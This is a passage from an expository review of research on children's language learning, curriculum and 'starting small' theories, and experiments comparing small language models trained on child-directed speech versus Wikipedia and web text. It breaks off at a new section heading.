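Children can form a grammar that is more consistent than the language they hear. In *Regularizing Unpredictable Variation*, Hudson Kam and Newport (2005) taught adults and young children a small invented language containing a word that worked somewhat like "the". The word appeared with nouns only some of the time, and no rule determined when. Adults used it about as often as they had heard it. Children were much more likely to adopt a consistent pattern of their own. Some always used the word, some never did, and a few used it only in certain kinds of sentence.

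Adults can regularise too, if the input is inconsistent enough. In *Getting it right by getting it wrong* (2009), Hudson Kam and Newport made one such word the most frequent and varied how many alternatives randomly replaced it. Adults reproduced the mixture when there were few alternatives, but used the most common word almost all the time when there were many. Adults learned even the rare words when each had its own consistent context, so they weren't just ignoring rare words. Children nearly always regularised the inconsistent forms, even in simpler mixtures that adults copied.

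These are brief lessons in a toy language, and children may behave differently with a language they need for everyday life. Singleton and Newport (2004), in *When learners surpass their models*, studied a deaf boy they call Simon, who learned American Sign Language (ASL) from deaf parents who had learned it only after childhood. An ASL verb of motion combines several meaningful parts, such as one for the path of the movement and another for the kind of object. Simon's parents got the movement parts right roughly 70% of the time. By age seven, Simon got them right nearly 90% of the time, about as often as children whose parents had signed from birth.

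Simon had no other fluent ASL signers to learn from, so he can't have copied that consistency from anyone. He did less well with the hand shapes that stand for kinds of object, which his parents used less reliably. He appears to have taken the form his parents used most often and made it the rule, which works only if the right form is common enough to stand out.

Simon is only one child, but Gleitman and colleagues describe similar results from earlier research. People who begin ASL late don't reliably master its small grammatical elements, yet children who learn from these late learners acquire a consistent set of them. Deaf children with no sign language to learn from invent gestures and arrange them into sentences with the appropriate participants, but don't seem to develop the small grammatical elements. So children can apparently make a system out of inconsistent grammatical material,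 but may need some material to start from.

### The nativist and usage-based readings

Nativists can point to several of these findings. Children improved on irregular input in ways adults mostly did not, as one would expect if young minds were specially equipped for language. Deaf children developed basic sentence structure without a language to copy. Nativists can also accept that input affects timing, because Universal Grammar doesn't specify which words are auxiliaries in English or how English marks the passive.

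The passive experiment fits usage-based theory, which predicts that children who hear more of a construction learn it earlier. Usage-based linguists can also explain regularisation without assuming any mechanism specific to language. A learner who has trouble remembering several competing forms may fall back on the most common one, and children have poorer memories than adults. The "less is more" hypothesis holds that such limits can help a learner. The children in the invented-language experiment also regularised in different directions, which is hard to reconcile with a single innate template for the missing rule. A nativist could answer that children innately require a rule but not any particular one.

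Most of the evidence fits either account, since both allow that input affects learning and that learners have biases. To test whether ordinary differences in caregivers' speech ever lead children to different rules, researchers would have to expose children to deliberately different versions of their own language for years, which would be unethical. They can teach invented languages instead, but a lesson lasting a few days is weak evidence of what a child does over several years. In Simon's case, which is closer to the long-term experiment, the input influenced which form became the rule, but the consistency came from him.

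### How much of the evidence compares child-directed with adult speech?

None of the studies above compares children who hear child-directed speech with children who hear speech between adults. Newport and colleagues compared mothers talking to their own children, and Vasilyeva and colleagues compared two kinds of story for children. A correlation among mothers can show that more questions go with faster growth, but not that child-directed speech as a whole works better than speech between adults.

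In *Does child-directed speech facilitate language development in all domains?*, Kempe, Ota and Schaeffler (2024) reviewed 942 papers on child-directed speech. They recorded which features of it each paper considered, what the children were supposed to learn, and whether the researchers had compared child-directed speech with other speech, such as speech between adults. Only 16.2% of the studies had made that comparison. Almost half of those were about whether the learner could tell the two kinds of speech apart, which is very different from learning grammar. Many of the rest concerned the sound of speech.

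Only 20 papers compared what children learned from the grammar or vocabulary of the two kinds of speech. None did so for pragmatics, the way speakers use language in context, or for features outside language. Kempe and colleagues found preliminary support in the 20 papers for a benefit from some specific features. This finding may not apply to all cultures, because the reference entry *Child-directed speech* (2024) reports that researchers have observed many of the benefits mainly in industrialised societies.

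Padovani and colleagues cite the review as a reason to doubt that child-directed speech is generally better for learning. The doubt is reasonable, but the review is not evidence that child-directed speech fails to help with grammar. The evidence on grammar is limited mainly because most researchers in the field never made the comparison.

Only 20 papers made the comparison for grammar and vocabulary, so null results, where researchers found no benefit, can explain only a small part of the gap. The exact number of null results is unclear. Kempe and colleagues wrote in a conference summary that 20 studies had shown benefits, but the journal article says only that 20 had made the comparison. The review also covered only peer-reviewed work, so some of the apparently missing research may be unpublished null results.

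## Why might simpler or ordered input help a learner?

Few researchers have tested whether child-directed speech helps children learn grammar, but there are several theories of why simple input, or input that gets harder over time, could help a learner. One starts from children's poor memories, another from the way neural networks learn, and others from the mathematics of optimisation and the way a good teacher picks examples. They disagree about whether the order of the input matters or only its contents.

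### Less is more

Elissa Newport was one of the psychologists who questioned the benefits of mothers' simple speech in 1977. In 1990, she proposed that children learn languages well partly because they can hold so little in memory. Her "less is more" hypothesis is about limits in the learner, so it could be true even if caregivers never simplified their speech.

The argument is easiest to follow for a language like ASL, where the learner has to work out which part of a sign goes with which part of its meaning. Suppose a sign has three parts and its meaning has three elements. There are seven ways to pick one or more parts and seven ways to pick one or more elements, which makes 49 possible pairings. A child who registers only two parts and two elements has three ways to pick from each, so only nine pairings to consider. An adult takes in the whole sign, and either has all 49 pairings to consider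 or memorises the sign without working out what its parts mean.

Newport's evidence came from deaf adults who had started ASL at different ages. According to the summary in *Under What Conditions Can Recursion Be Learned?* (Poletiek, Conway and colleagues, 2018), people who had signed from birth outscored early learners on grammar, who in turn outscored late learners. The groups also made different mistakes. Late learners used whole forms where they didn't fit, while young native learners tended to leave parts out, as if they had analysed the sign but not yet mastered all of it.

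Children differ from adults in many ways besides memory, so other researchers tried to give adults a childlike handicap. Poletiek and colleagues describe an experiment by Cochran and colleagues, who taught adults a modified version of ASL while some of them did a distracting second task. The undistracted adults learned more rigidly and were worse at using the signs in new contexts. Ludden and Gupta, however, found no benefit from a similar handicap when adults learned an artificial grammar. In *No Childhood Advantage in the Acquisition of Skill*, older children and adults learned an artificial language rule better than younger children did, the opposite of what the hypothesis suggests. This result doesn't settle who does best after years of exposure, because a short laboratory task may favour adults, who learn faster at first.

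### Elman's network

Elman (1993), in *Learning and development in neural networks*, tested a closely related idea on a neural network, a set of simple units linked by connections with adjustable strengths, called weights. The network learned to predict the next word of a sentence. After each word, it copied the activity of its 70 internal units and used that copy as input alongside the next word. The copy was its only record of the earlier words. This design is called a simple recurrent network.

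Elman wrote an artificial grammar with about two dozen words. Verbs agreed with their subjects, and some required an object while others could not take one. Nouns could have relative clauses, as in "boys who chase dogs see girls". To predict "see" and not "sees" in that sentence, the network had to keep track of the plural "boys" across the words in between. The network received each word as an arbitrary code, so nothing in the input marked it as a noun, a verb or a plural.

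When Elman trained the network on the full language from the start, it failed even on the sentences in its training set. It could get agreement right between the main subject and a distant verb but wrong between a neighbouring subject and verb inside a relative clause.

Elman then divided training into five phases of 10,000 sentences, with five passes through each set. The first phase had no relative clauses, and the share of sentences containing them then rose to 25%, 50%, 75% and 100%. This time the network learned the language and handled new sentences well. Its predictions scored 0.852 on a measure of how closely they matched the real probabilities of the next word, where 1 is a perfect match.

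Elman did not think the staged version was a good model of childhood, because children hear complex sentences from the beginning. In another simulation, he kept the full language throughout and changed the network's memory instead. At first he wiped the fed-back copy after every third or fourth word. He then lengthened the interval in stages and stopped wiping the copy in the last phase. The first phase took 12 passes instead of five, but the network eventually performed as well as it had with staged sentences.

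Both methods limit what the network can use in the same way. A network that loses its memory every few words can learn only from short sentences and fragments. These still show which words are nouns, which are plural and which verbs take objects. Once the network has learned those distinctions, it can use them to make sense of relative clauses.

Early training has this much influence partly because a network becomes harder to change. In Elman's network, the adjustment to the weight $w_{ij}$ from unit $j$ to an output unit $i$ was:

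$$\Delta w_{ij} = \eta \times f'(\text{net}_i) \times \text{error}_i \times a_j$$

Here $\eta$ is the learning rate, $a_j$ is the activity of the sending unit, and $f'$ is the slope of the curve that turns the receiving unit's total input into its activity. For the S-shaped curve that Elman used, the slope is $a(1-a)$, where $a$ is the receiving unit's activity. That gives 0.25 when the unit is half active, but about 0.01 when its activity reaches 0.99. The same error therefore changes the weight about 25 times less. Weights tend to grow during training and push units towards those extremes, so the network becomes more rigid whether what it has learned is right or wrong. (With the error measure that language models use today, this effect disappears at the output units, though not necessarily deeper in the network.)

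### When starting small teaches the wrong rule

Rigidity can also make staged input harmful. Elman's example is "exclusive or", a rule whose output is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1:

| Inputs | Exclusive or | Ordinary or |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 0 | 1 |

The two rules differ only in the last row. If the experimenter holds that row back until late in training, the network learns ordinary "or", which fits everything it has seen. It typically can't recover when that row is added. Gleitman and colleagues had the same worry about children, who might form a word-order rule if they heard only single-clause sentences.

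Whether starting small helps depends on what the small sample leaves out. Elman's simple sentences lacked relative clauses but contained nothing that would mislead the network about them. The first three rows of the table, however, leave out the only case where two rules give different answers.

### Rohde and Plaut's replication

Rohde and Plaut repeated Elman's staged-sentence experiment with similar networks in *Simple Recurrent Networks and Natural Language* (1997) and got the opposite result. They extended this work in *Language acquisition in the absence of explicit negative evidence* (1999).

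Their 1997 study used six artificial languages. One had only grammatical rules, much like Elman's. The other five added restrictions based on meaning. For instance, anyone could walk, but only a human could walk something else, and the thing walked had to be a dog. These five differed in how often a relative clause had to make sense with the noun it described.

For each of six artificial languages, Rohde and Plaut trained 20 networks on a corpus in which 75% of sentences had relative clauses, and another 20 on a staged sequence that began with no relative clauses and built up to the same corpus. Both groups made 26 passes in total. The staged networks did not do better on any language, and overall they did worse. Their disadvantage was larger when the clauses always made sense with their nouns, as they do in real languages.

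Rohde and Plaut then looked for a case where staging would help, and found one by making every sentence in the final corpus complex and removing every connection between a relative clause and the rest of the sentence, including agreement. In that language, staging cut the average error from 0.105 to 0.064. But real relative clauses contain many hints about the nouns they describe. For example, a clause about barking makes it easier to remember that the subject was a dog.

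They also argued that staging the input is unnecessary because recurrent networks already learn links between neighbouring words before links between more distant ones. A network trained only on simple sentences may even learn to represent them inefficiently, and then have to restructure those representations.

It is less clear why Elman's network failed on the full language. Rohde and Plaut used a much lower learning rate and much larger starting weights than Elman did. When they switched to settings like his, the error of networks trained on the full language from the start rose from 0.0042 to 0.088. Poor settings could therefore explain the failure, but they don't explain Elman's success with staged sentences, because the staged networks did even worse under those settings, with an error of 0.107.

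The 1997 study did not directly test a growing memory, but Poletiek and colleagues report that Rohde and Plaut's simulations showed no advantage for one either. In his reply to the longer paper, Marcus (1999) addressed a larger question than whether to start small, namely whether simple recurrent networks remove the need for learning devices specific to language.

Experiments with people give the idea some support. Poletiek and colleagues taught adults artificial grammars with embedded structures, like the one in "The cat the dog chased ran away". Participants who started with the simplest strings learned better than those who saw the same strings in random order. In a further experiment, ordering the strings by number of embeddings helped more than ordering them by length. These were adults learning tiny languages, but the result suggests that sentence length may be a poor way to order a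 training corpus, since a long sentence can have a simple structure.

### Curricula as a way to search

Yoshua Bengio and colleagues brought the idea into modern machine learning with *Curriculum Learning* (2009). They treated training as a search across a landscape where each position is a setting of the model's weights and the height is the model's error with those weights. Training takes small steps downhill, so it can get stuck in a shallow valley when there is a deeper one elsewhere.

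One remedy in mathematics is a continuation method. It begins with a smoothed version of the landscape, which has fewer valleys, and gradually restores the detail. Bengio and colleagues suggested that easy examples could do the smoothing. If $P(z)$ is the share of example $z$ in the full training set, then at stage $\lambda$ of the curriculum the model trains on:

$$Q_\lambda(z) \propto W_\lambda(z)\,P(z)$$

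The weight $W_\lambda(z)$ lies between 0 and 1. It starts high for easy examples and low for hard ones, and it can only rise. By the last stage every weight is 1, so the model trains on the full set. The variety of the examples must also increase at each stage.

A model that sees easier examples first may learn faster, because it spends less time on examples that are still too hard to be useful. It may also reach a lower minimum of the training error, and so finish with a better score. In one test, Bengio and colleagues trained a language model first on text containing only the 5,000 most common words, then added 5,000 more at a time up to 20,000. Its final score was slightly better than that of a model trained with the full vocabulary throughout.

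Elgaar and Amiri (2026), in *Curriculum Learning for LLM Pretraining*, give a related argument based on noise. Each training example pulls the weights in some direction, called its gradient, and the pulls of different examples partly cancel out. The gradient noise scale measures how much they disagree:

$$\mathcal{B} = \frac{\text{total variance of the gradients}}{(\text{length of the average gradient})^2}$$

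If four examples would change a single weight by 1, 1, 1 and 1, the noise scale is 0. With changes of 3, −1, 3 and −1, the average is still 1 but the variance is 4, so the noise scale is 4. The changes from hard examples may vary more. If so, leaving those examples until later would keep the early steps steadier. Elgaar and Amiri derive this from a simplified landscape with a single valley, and present it as motivation for their experiments, not as a proof about language models.

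A curriculum can still fail under either argument. It works only if the easy examples lead the learner towards a good solution to the full task, and in the "exclusive or" case they led it away from one.

### Caregivers as teachers

A teacher can also help by choosing informative examples, whatever order they come in. Suppose you want someone to guess that you have in mind the whole numbers from 1 to 10, and you can name only two of them. Naming 1 and 10 is much more helpful than naming 5 and 6, although all four numbers are equally correct. Formally, a teacher who wants to convey a hypothesis $h$ prefers the data $d$ that would make the learner most confident of it:

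$$P_{\text{teacher}}(d \mid h) \propto P_{\text{learner}}(h \mid d)$$

In *Infant-directed speech is consistent with teaching* (2016), Baxter Eaves and colleagues applied this theory to English vowels. They worked out which sounds an ideal teacher would produce for an infant-like learner, and found that these shared many features with the sounds caregivers produce. The ideal teacher even made some vowels less distinct from one another, a feature of caregivers' speech that other researchers had taken as a sign that caregivers aren't teaching.

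This resemblance doesn't prove that caregivers speak as they do in order to teach, and findings about vowels may not apply to grammar. Eaves and colleagues also found that the teaching examples improved recognition of ordinary adult speech only in the kind of learner they were designed for. If the same is true of text, sentences that suit a two-year-old may not suit a language model.

### An ideal learner for whom order doesn't matter

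Most of these theories assume that learners are imperfect. An ideal Bayesian learner keeps every possible hypothesis in mind and forgets nothing. It starts with a prior probability $P(h)$ for each hypothesis, such as each possible grammar. After each piece of data, it multiplies that number by the probability of the data under the hypothesis:

$$P(h \mid d_1, \dots, d_n) \propto P(h) \times P(d_1 \mid h) \times P(d_2 \mid h) \times \dots \times P(d_n \mid h)$$

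Multiplication gives the same answer in any order, so a curriculum can't change what this learner finally believes. But the formula assumes that each sentence is independent of the others once the grammar is fixed. If the learner knew that a teacher had arranged the sentences, it could also learn from their order.

The *choice* of data still matters, including what is missing from it. Suppose one grammar allows ten equally common types of sentence, and a looser grammar allows those ten plus ten more, all equally common. A sentence from the original ten has a probability of 1/10 under the stricter grammar and 1/20 under the looser one. After ten such sentences, the evidence favours the stricter grammar by $2^{10}$, or 1,024 to 1, even though nobody has corrected the learner. Rohde (2004), in *Learnability, stochastic input, and connectionist networks*, calls this implicit negative evidence.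 Regier and Gahl (2004) showed that a simple Bayesian learner could use missing patterns to learn a piece of grammatical knowledge that other researchers had argued must be innate. Such evidence could also correct a child who thinks that any auxiliary may move to the front of a question, since that rule predicts many questions the child never hears.

Amy Perfors, Joshua Tenenbaum and Terry Regier applied the Bayesian approach to child-directed speech in *The learnability of abstract syntactic principles* (2011). They took adults' speech to one child, Adam, from CHILDES and replaced each word with its grammatical category, which left about 2,300 distinct sentence types. They compared several kinds of grammar, including a memorised list of sentences, grammars that only link each word to the next, and grammars with phrase structure. The prior favoured shorter grammars, and the likelihood favoured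 grammars that fit the data closely without allowing much else.

A grammar without phrase structure scored best when the corpus contained only the few most frequent sentence types. After Perfors and colleagues added the rarer types, a phrase-structure grammar scored best because it could cover the variety with fewer rules. That grammar could also handle questions like the one about the smiling boy, although the corpus contained none. The evidence for the rule was indirect, since it came from sentences of other kinds. The result also suggests that a corpus limited to the most common sentence types could hide the structure of the language.

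Perfors and colleagues showed that an ideal learner could find the evidence in the input, but not that a child could. They gave their learner the word categories and the kinds of grammar to compare, while a child would have to search a vast number of possibilities with a limited memory.

### A gradient learner, for whom order can matter

A language model doesn't keep a list of hypotheses. It has one current setting of its weights, which it adjusts a little after each batch of text. A learner with a single weight $x$ is enough to show why order can matter. Each example is a target $a$, and the learner moves part of the way towards it:

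$$x \leftarrow x - r(x - a)$$

The learning rate $r$ sets the size of the step. Suppose $x$ starts at 0 and the learner sees the targets 0 and 1 once each:

| Learning rate | Order 0, then 1 | Order 1, then 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5, then 0.5 | 0 → 0 → 0.5 | 0 → 0.5 → 0.25 |
| 0.5, then 0.1 | 0 → 0 → 0.1 | 0 → 0.5 → 0.45 |

With a constant rate, the learner ends up closer to 1 when it sees 1 last. With a falling rate, it ends up closer to 1 when it sees 1 *first*, because the later step is too small to undo the earlier one. The formula for the final value shows why:

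$$x = r_1(1 - r_2)\,a_1 + r_2\,a_2$$

At a constant learning rate of 0.5, the first target has a weight of 0.25 and the last has a weight of 0.5. If the rate falls from 0.5 to 0.1, the weights are 0.45 and 0.1. If it falls from 1/2 to 1/3, both weights are 1/3 and the order makes no difference. So even for a gradient learner, the effect of order depends on the learning rate.

This toy learner's loss has only one valley. If the learner cycled through both targets many times while the learning rate fell slowly towards zero, it would settle near 0.5 whichever target came first. A network whose loss has many valleys might end up in a different place depending on the order, because an early example can put it on a path that later examples don't reverse.

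### Predictions for language models

| Theory | Prediction for a language model |
|---|---|
| Less is more | A model should generalise better if it starts with access to only a few preceding words, even on ordinary text |
| Starting small | Simple sentences first should raise the final score, but only if the full text is too hard to learn from at the outset |
| Rohde and Plaut | Staging should make no difference or do harm, because the model already learns short-range patterns first |
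| Curricula as a way to search | Easy-to-hard order should speed up learning and may raise the final score, and hard-to-easy order should lose the benefit |
| Caregivers as teachers | Well-chosen examples should help, but examples chosen for children may not suit a model |
| Ideal Bayesian learner | Shuffling the text should change nothing, while adding or removing informative sentences should matter |

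Only some of these predictions conflict. For example, a model could benefit from better-chosen text even if the order of that text had no effect. In *Is Child-Directed Speech Effective Training Data for Language Models?*, Feng, Goodman and Frank (2024) found that ordering CHILDES by the child's age made a negligible difference. This is evidence against the usefulness of that order, but not against choosing the text carefully.

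An experimenter testing the effect of order has to give every model the same sentences and learning rate schedule. Comparing the results with those from the reversed order also helps, since any sorting changes which topics come early as well as how hard the early text is. The learning rate usually falls towards the end of training, so a model that sees complex sentences last makes its smallest updates on them. If only those sentences distinguish a hierarchical rule from a linear one, the model may already have settled on the linear rule by the time it reaches them.

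## Do language models learn more from child-directed speech than from other text?

Researchers test whether child-directed speech is good training text by training identical models on equal amounts of text from different sources and comparing what the models learn. They call this controlled rearing, after experiments that raise animals in a restricted environment. They usually compare child-directed speech from CHILDES with text from Wikipedia. Models trained on child-directed speech do better on some tests and worse on others, and two teams got opposite results on the same test.

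### BabyBERTa

Much of the interest in child-directed speech as training text goes back to BabyBERTa, a small masked-word model that Huebner, Sulem and colleagues (2021) trained on about 5 million words of American child-directed speech. BabyBERTa scored 80.5% on Zorro, a grammar test they wrote for it. RoBERTa-base, a standard model with about 15 times as many parameters, scored 81.0% after training on 30 billion words, or 6,000 times as many.

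Most of the improvement came from the training method rather than the text. Ordinary masked training leaves some of the words the model has to predict visible in the input, so the model only has to copy them. When Huebner and colleagues stopped doing this, the score with the same child-directed speech rose from 56.4% to 80.5%.

The near-tie with RoBERTa-base also depends on how the experimenter scores a sentence. Huebner and colleagues gave the models each sentence with no words hidden. When they hid one word at a time, RoBERTa-base rose to 90.2%, while BabyBERTa averaged 78.0% over ten training runs (the 80.5% was the best of three runs). Scored the same way, a RoBERTa-base model trained on 10 million words of Wikipedia and self-published books reached 78.1%, so a fairly small amount of adult text gave about the same result. *BabyBERTa 2*, a download page for the model on Hugging Face, lists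 scores on a later version of Zorro of 80.3% for the best BabyBERTa and 82.6% for RoBERTa-base.

A second experiment by Huebner and colleagues gives better evidence about the effect of the text itself. They trained BabyBERTa on three corpora of roughly equal size, having chosen Zorro's words so that, taken together, they were about equally common in all three. The model scored 79.0% with news articles, many of them rewritten for schoolchildren, 77.2% with child-directed speech and 73.0% with Wikipedia. Variety also helped, as a mixture of the three sources gave 83.8%, compared with 78.9% for the same amount of Wikipedia alone. Feng and colleagues later found that models trained on CHILDES also did worse than models trained on more varied corpora.

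The four-point gap is small compared with the effect of how the models are scored. When Padovani and colleagues ran two of the published BabyBERTa models through their own software, the models scored only 66% and 68% on Zorro. Scores are therefore safe to compare only within a study.

### Three languages and two kinds of model

Padovani and colleagues repeated the comparison between CHILDES and Wikipedia in English, French and German. In each language, they trained a next-word model similar to GPT-2 and a masked model similar to RoBERTa on each corpus. The two corpora were matched in size within each language, at between 2.3 and 4.3 million words. They trained every model three times from different random starting points and averaged the scores. They tested the models on BLiMP and Zorro, and also on CLAMS, a set of minimal pairs in several languages that tests only subject-verb agreement.

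| Test | Next-word model, CHILDES | Next-word model, Wikipedia | Masked model, CHILDES | Masked model, Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLiMP (English) | 61% | 61% | 59% | 59% |
| Zorro (English) | 76% | 69% | 66% | 67% |
| CLAMS, English | 60% | 71% | 57% | 63% |
| CLAMS, French | 64% | 80% | 59% | 69% |
| CLAMS, German | 69% | 81% | 70% | 75% |

Child-directed speech did better in only one of these ten comparisons, the next-word model tested on Zorro, and that advantage comes almost entirely from questions. Six of Zorro's 23 types of pair are explicitly about questions. The CHILDES model averaged 81% on those six and the Wikipedia model 55%, while both averaged about 74% on the other 17.

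The reason is that questions are common in CHILDES but make up only 0.07% of the sentences in English Wikipedia. One type of pair in Zorro consists of a question, such as "Will Sarah ever sing?", and an ungrammatical statement, such as "Sarah will ever sing." The Wikipedia model chose correctly in only 8% of these pairs, far below the 50% expected from guessing. Its training data contained so few questions that it gave the statement a higher probability, regardless of what it had learned about the word "ever".

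The advantage is real, since knowing how questions work is part of knowing English, but it comes from one kind of sentence that encyclopedias leave out and doesn't extend to the rest of the grammar. The two models tied overall on the other 17 types but differed widely on some of them. The CHILDES model did much better on sentences with a missing object or other participant (86% to 43%), while the Wikipedia model did much better on irregular verbs (93% to 74%) and on agreement across a prepositional phrase (83% to 55%).

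### Controlling for word frequency

CLAMS could instead be unfair to models trained on CHILDES, because some of its words are much rarer there than in Wikipedia. For example, "author" occurs twice in CHILDES and 673 times in Wikipedia.

Padovani and colleagues therefore built a new version called FIT-CLAMS. From the words that occur in both corpora, they selected present-tense verbs and nouns for people and animals, keeping only those that appear in both the singular and the plural. They sorted these words into ten frequency bands and picked from across the range, so that each test would include both rare and common words. They did this once with word frequencies from CHILDES and once with those from Wikipedia, producing two sets of test sentences. In the CHILDES set, the nouns range from "roommate", which occurs twice, to "daddy", the most common.

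FIT-CLAMS also differs from CLAMS in which word varies within a pair. CLAMS changes the verb, as in "The pilot smiles" and "The pilot smile", while FIT-CLAMS changes the subject, as in "The farmer arrives" and "The farmers arrives". The experimenters compare only the probability of "arrives" in the two sentences. Because the verb is the same in both, its own frequency and the way the software splits it into tokens can't favour either sentence.

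| Language | CHILDES model, CHILDES set | CHILDES model, Wikipedia set | Wikipedia model, CHILDES set | Wikipedia model, Wikipedia set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 63% | 63% | 72% | 75% |
| French | 78% | 67% | 86% | 88% |
| German | 73% | 69% | 83% | 82% |

Word frequency can affect the scores. The French CHILDES model scored 11 points lower when the test words came from the Wikipedia set. But the Wikipedia model scored higher in all three languages even on the set built from CHILDES frequencies, so unfamiliar words don't explain its lead on agreement. Padovani and colleagues suggest that some of the difference may arise because caregivers sometimes leave the ending off a verb, but they have not tested this by correcting the transcripts. FIT-CLAMS also covers only one area of grammar, and each set uses at most ten nouns as subjects and ten verbs as main verbs.

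They then tried to measure how far each model relied on common words. A model that has learned the agreement rule should apply it to rare words as well as common ones, whereas a model that has memorised word combinations should do well mainly on common ones. For each simple pair, they calculated how strongly the model favoured the correct subject:

$$\Delta P = \log P(\text{arrives} \mid \text{The farmer}) - \log P(\text{arrives} \mid \text{The farmers})$$

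A regression then estimated how much of the variation in this number could be explained by the frequencies of the verb and the two nouns. The French Wikipedia model had the highest accuracy and depended least on word frequency, while the English CHILDES model had the lowest accuracy and depended on it most. Across all the models, however, the correlation between accuracy and dependence on frequency was only −0.34. If there were no real relation, a correlation at least that strong would still turn up about one time in ten (p = 0.10). The comparison also covered only six combinations of language and corpus, with three training runs each.

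Padovani and colleagues think repetition may be the cause. A model can predict repeated phrases from memory, so it has less need of a general rule. Consistent with this, the English next-word model stopped improving on unseen text after about 48,000 training steps with CHILDES, compared with about 64,000 with Wikipedia. The explanation is plausible, but the regression is too weak to establish it.

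### The opposite result in French and English

Binyamin and Sulem (2026), in *Learning from Child-directed Speech in Two-language Scenarios*, also compared CHILDES with Wikipedia on CLAMS. They trained BabyBERTa models from scratch on 2.5 million tokens of each, in English and in French, and the models trained on child-directed speech scored higher in both languages. The table shows their results alongside those of the masked models in the earlier study.

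| Study | English, CHILDES | English, Wikipedia | French, CHILDES | French, Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Padovani and colleagues | 57% | 63% | 59% | 69% |
| Binyamin and Sulem | 58.8% | 50.3% | 59.5% | 51.0% |

The two studies' results for child-directed speech are within two points of each other. Their results for Wikipedia differ because Binyamin and Sulem's Wikipedia models did no better than guessing. The amount of text can't fully explain this difference, since the French corpora were of similar size in both studies.

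The training settings are a more likely cause. Huebner and colleagues chose BabyBERTa's settings by checking how well it predicted child-directed speech, so they may suit short utterances better than encyclopedia sentences. When Binyamin and Sulem trained a standard RoBERTa model on the same text, the lead of child-directed speech shrank from more than eight points to less than two in English, but stayed at almost nine in French.

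Binyamin and Sulem's bilingual models also raise doubts about the Wikipedia scores. Replacing half the English Wikipedia text with French Wikipedia raised a BabyBERTa model's English score from 50.3% to 63.1%, well above the bilingual CHILDES model's 53.9%. They suggest that Wikipedia's uniform style helps a model transfer grammar from one language to the other. But in their experiments with larger corpora, the bilingual Wikipedia model scored only 50.1%. Such large swings suggest that training was unstable, which makes it hard to attribute either result to the text.

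Training on Wikipedia gave better results on tasks that depend more on meaning. After further training on each task, the English Wikipedia model scored 45.6 on SQuAD, a test of answering questions about a passage. The CHILDES model scored 23.4, even though the English CHILDES text contains roughly 180,000 question-and-answer exchanges. SQuAD's passages come from Wikipedia, which gives the Wikipedia model an advantage, but that model also led by six points on a test of whether one sentence follows from another.

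Studies in other languages don't settle the disagreement. Padovani and colleagues report that Salhan and colleagues (2024) found training on CHILDES worked better than training on Wikipedia in French, German, Chinese and Japanese. In German, Bunzeck and colleagues found small differences between mixes of sentence types. The fragments typical of child-directed speech helped models learn words, while more complex sentences helped them learn grammar.

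### Completing sentences

Minimal pairs don't require a model to produce any language. Bunzeck and Zarrieß argue that these tests therefore miss the main benefit usage-based theory expects of frames, which is to help children say simple things correctly early on. They tested instead whether models could finish a frame.

They trained five models of the same design, each on 10 million words from a different corpus. The first corpus was child-directed speech from CHILDES, and the second was the BabyLM corpus. The third was FineWeb-edu, a collection of web pages filtered for educational value. The fourth contained only web sentences of up to six words, and the fifth was TinyDialogues, a set of artificial conversations with children written by a language model.

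Each model then completed 100 frames three times each. Half the frames were common openings in children's own speech, such as "I like to play with my ...", and half came from web text, such as "It is one of the most ...". Bunzeck and Zarrieß left out openings that were frequent in the CHILDES or full web training text, so that a model couldn't succeed by repeating a memorised sentence. A larger language model judged whether each completion was grammatically acceptable, and it agreed with human labels on 95.9% of a sample of 1,000. The table gives the share of acceptable completions beside the scores on minimal pairs, including MultiBLiMP, which tests grammatical agreement in sentences adapted from real texts.

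| Training text | Child frames | Web frames | BLiMP | Zorro | MultiBLiMP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CHILDES | 92.8% | 44.1% | 63.7% | 73.8% | 58.6% |
| BabyLM corpus | 80.9% | 37.5% | 67.4% | 81.0% | 82.6% |
| Educational web text | 44.1% | 21.1% | 68.0% | 76.6% | 91.0% |
| Short web sentences | 59.9% | 38.2% | 61.9% | 68.7% | 52.9% |
| TinyDialogues | 91.4% | 61.8% | 61.3% | 68.8% | 57.4% |

The model trained on educational web text scored best on BLiMP and MultiBLiMP but was the worst at completing frames of either kind. The CHILDES model was far better at completing frames but scored lower than the web-text model on all three sets of minimal pairs. Bunzeck and Zarrieß describe this as a difference between production and comprehension. "Comprehension" overstates what the minimal-pair tests measure, because a model can give the right sentence a higher probability without understanding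 it.

The CHILDES model also learned to complete frames much sooner. After a tenth of the training, it completed "I like to play with my" with "toys", while the web model completed it with "be a few of the world". The web model produced almost no acceptable completions until it had trained on its whole corpus once.

One reason may be that child-directed speech leaves fewer options open. Bunzeck and Zarrieß measured a model's uncertainty about the next word by its entropy:

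$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$$

Here $p_i$ is the probability the model gives to token $i$. After "Give me the", the CHILDES model's predictions had an entropy of 6.0 bits, equivalent to choosing among $2^{6.0} = 64$ equally likely tokens. Its most likely tokens included "one", "car" and "other". The web model's predictions had an entropy of 7.4 bits, equivalent to about 170 tokens, and favoured abstract words such as "opportunity".

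### Better production or a matching test?

A model trained on speech to children has an obvious advantage in completing sentences that children begin. But matching styles doesn't fully explain the results, because the web model came last even on frames from web text, with 21.1% to the CHILDES model's 44.1%.

Length is harder to rule out. The web model's completions were usually 15 to 20 words long, and the CHILDES model's were much shorter. Each extra word adds another chance of a mistake. If a model had a 95% chance of adding each word without an error, a five-word completion would be error-free 77% of the time, but an 18-word completion only 40% of the time. The web model might therefore produce fewer acceptable sentences just because its sentences are longer.

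The model trained on short web sentences scored 38.2% on web frames, not significantly different from the CHILDES model's 44.1% (p = 0.625). Short training sentences could account for most of the CHILDES model's advantage there. But on child frames the CHILDES model still scored far higher, 92.8% to 59.9%, so length can't explain its whole advantage. Matching style may account for some of that gap, and so may vocabulary. The short web sentences contain about 341,000 different words, more than eight times as many as CHILDES, which makes them a poor control for length alone.

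TinyDialogues had the smallest vocabulary, and the model trained on it did best on web frames. If a small vocabulary and predictable sentences help, a corpus doesn't need to contain real speech to children. Bunzeck and Zarrieß say their design can't separate these causes.

An acceptable sentence may still be strange. Given the web frame "In short, the", the CHILDES model at the end of training produced "In short, the green one?" The judge assessed only whether a sentence was acceptable by itself, not whether anyone would write it. The experiment is good evidence that child-directed speech gets a small model to produce short, correct sentences sooner, but weak evidence that the model has learned more grammar, since a model that attempted only easy sentences would get a similar score.

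### Word meanings and recorded speech

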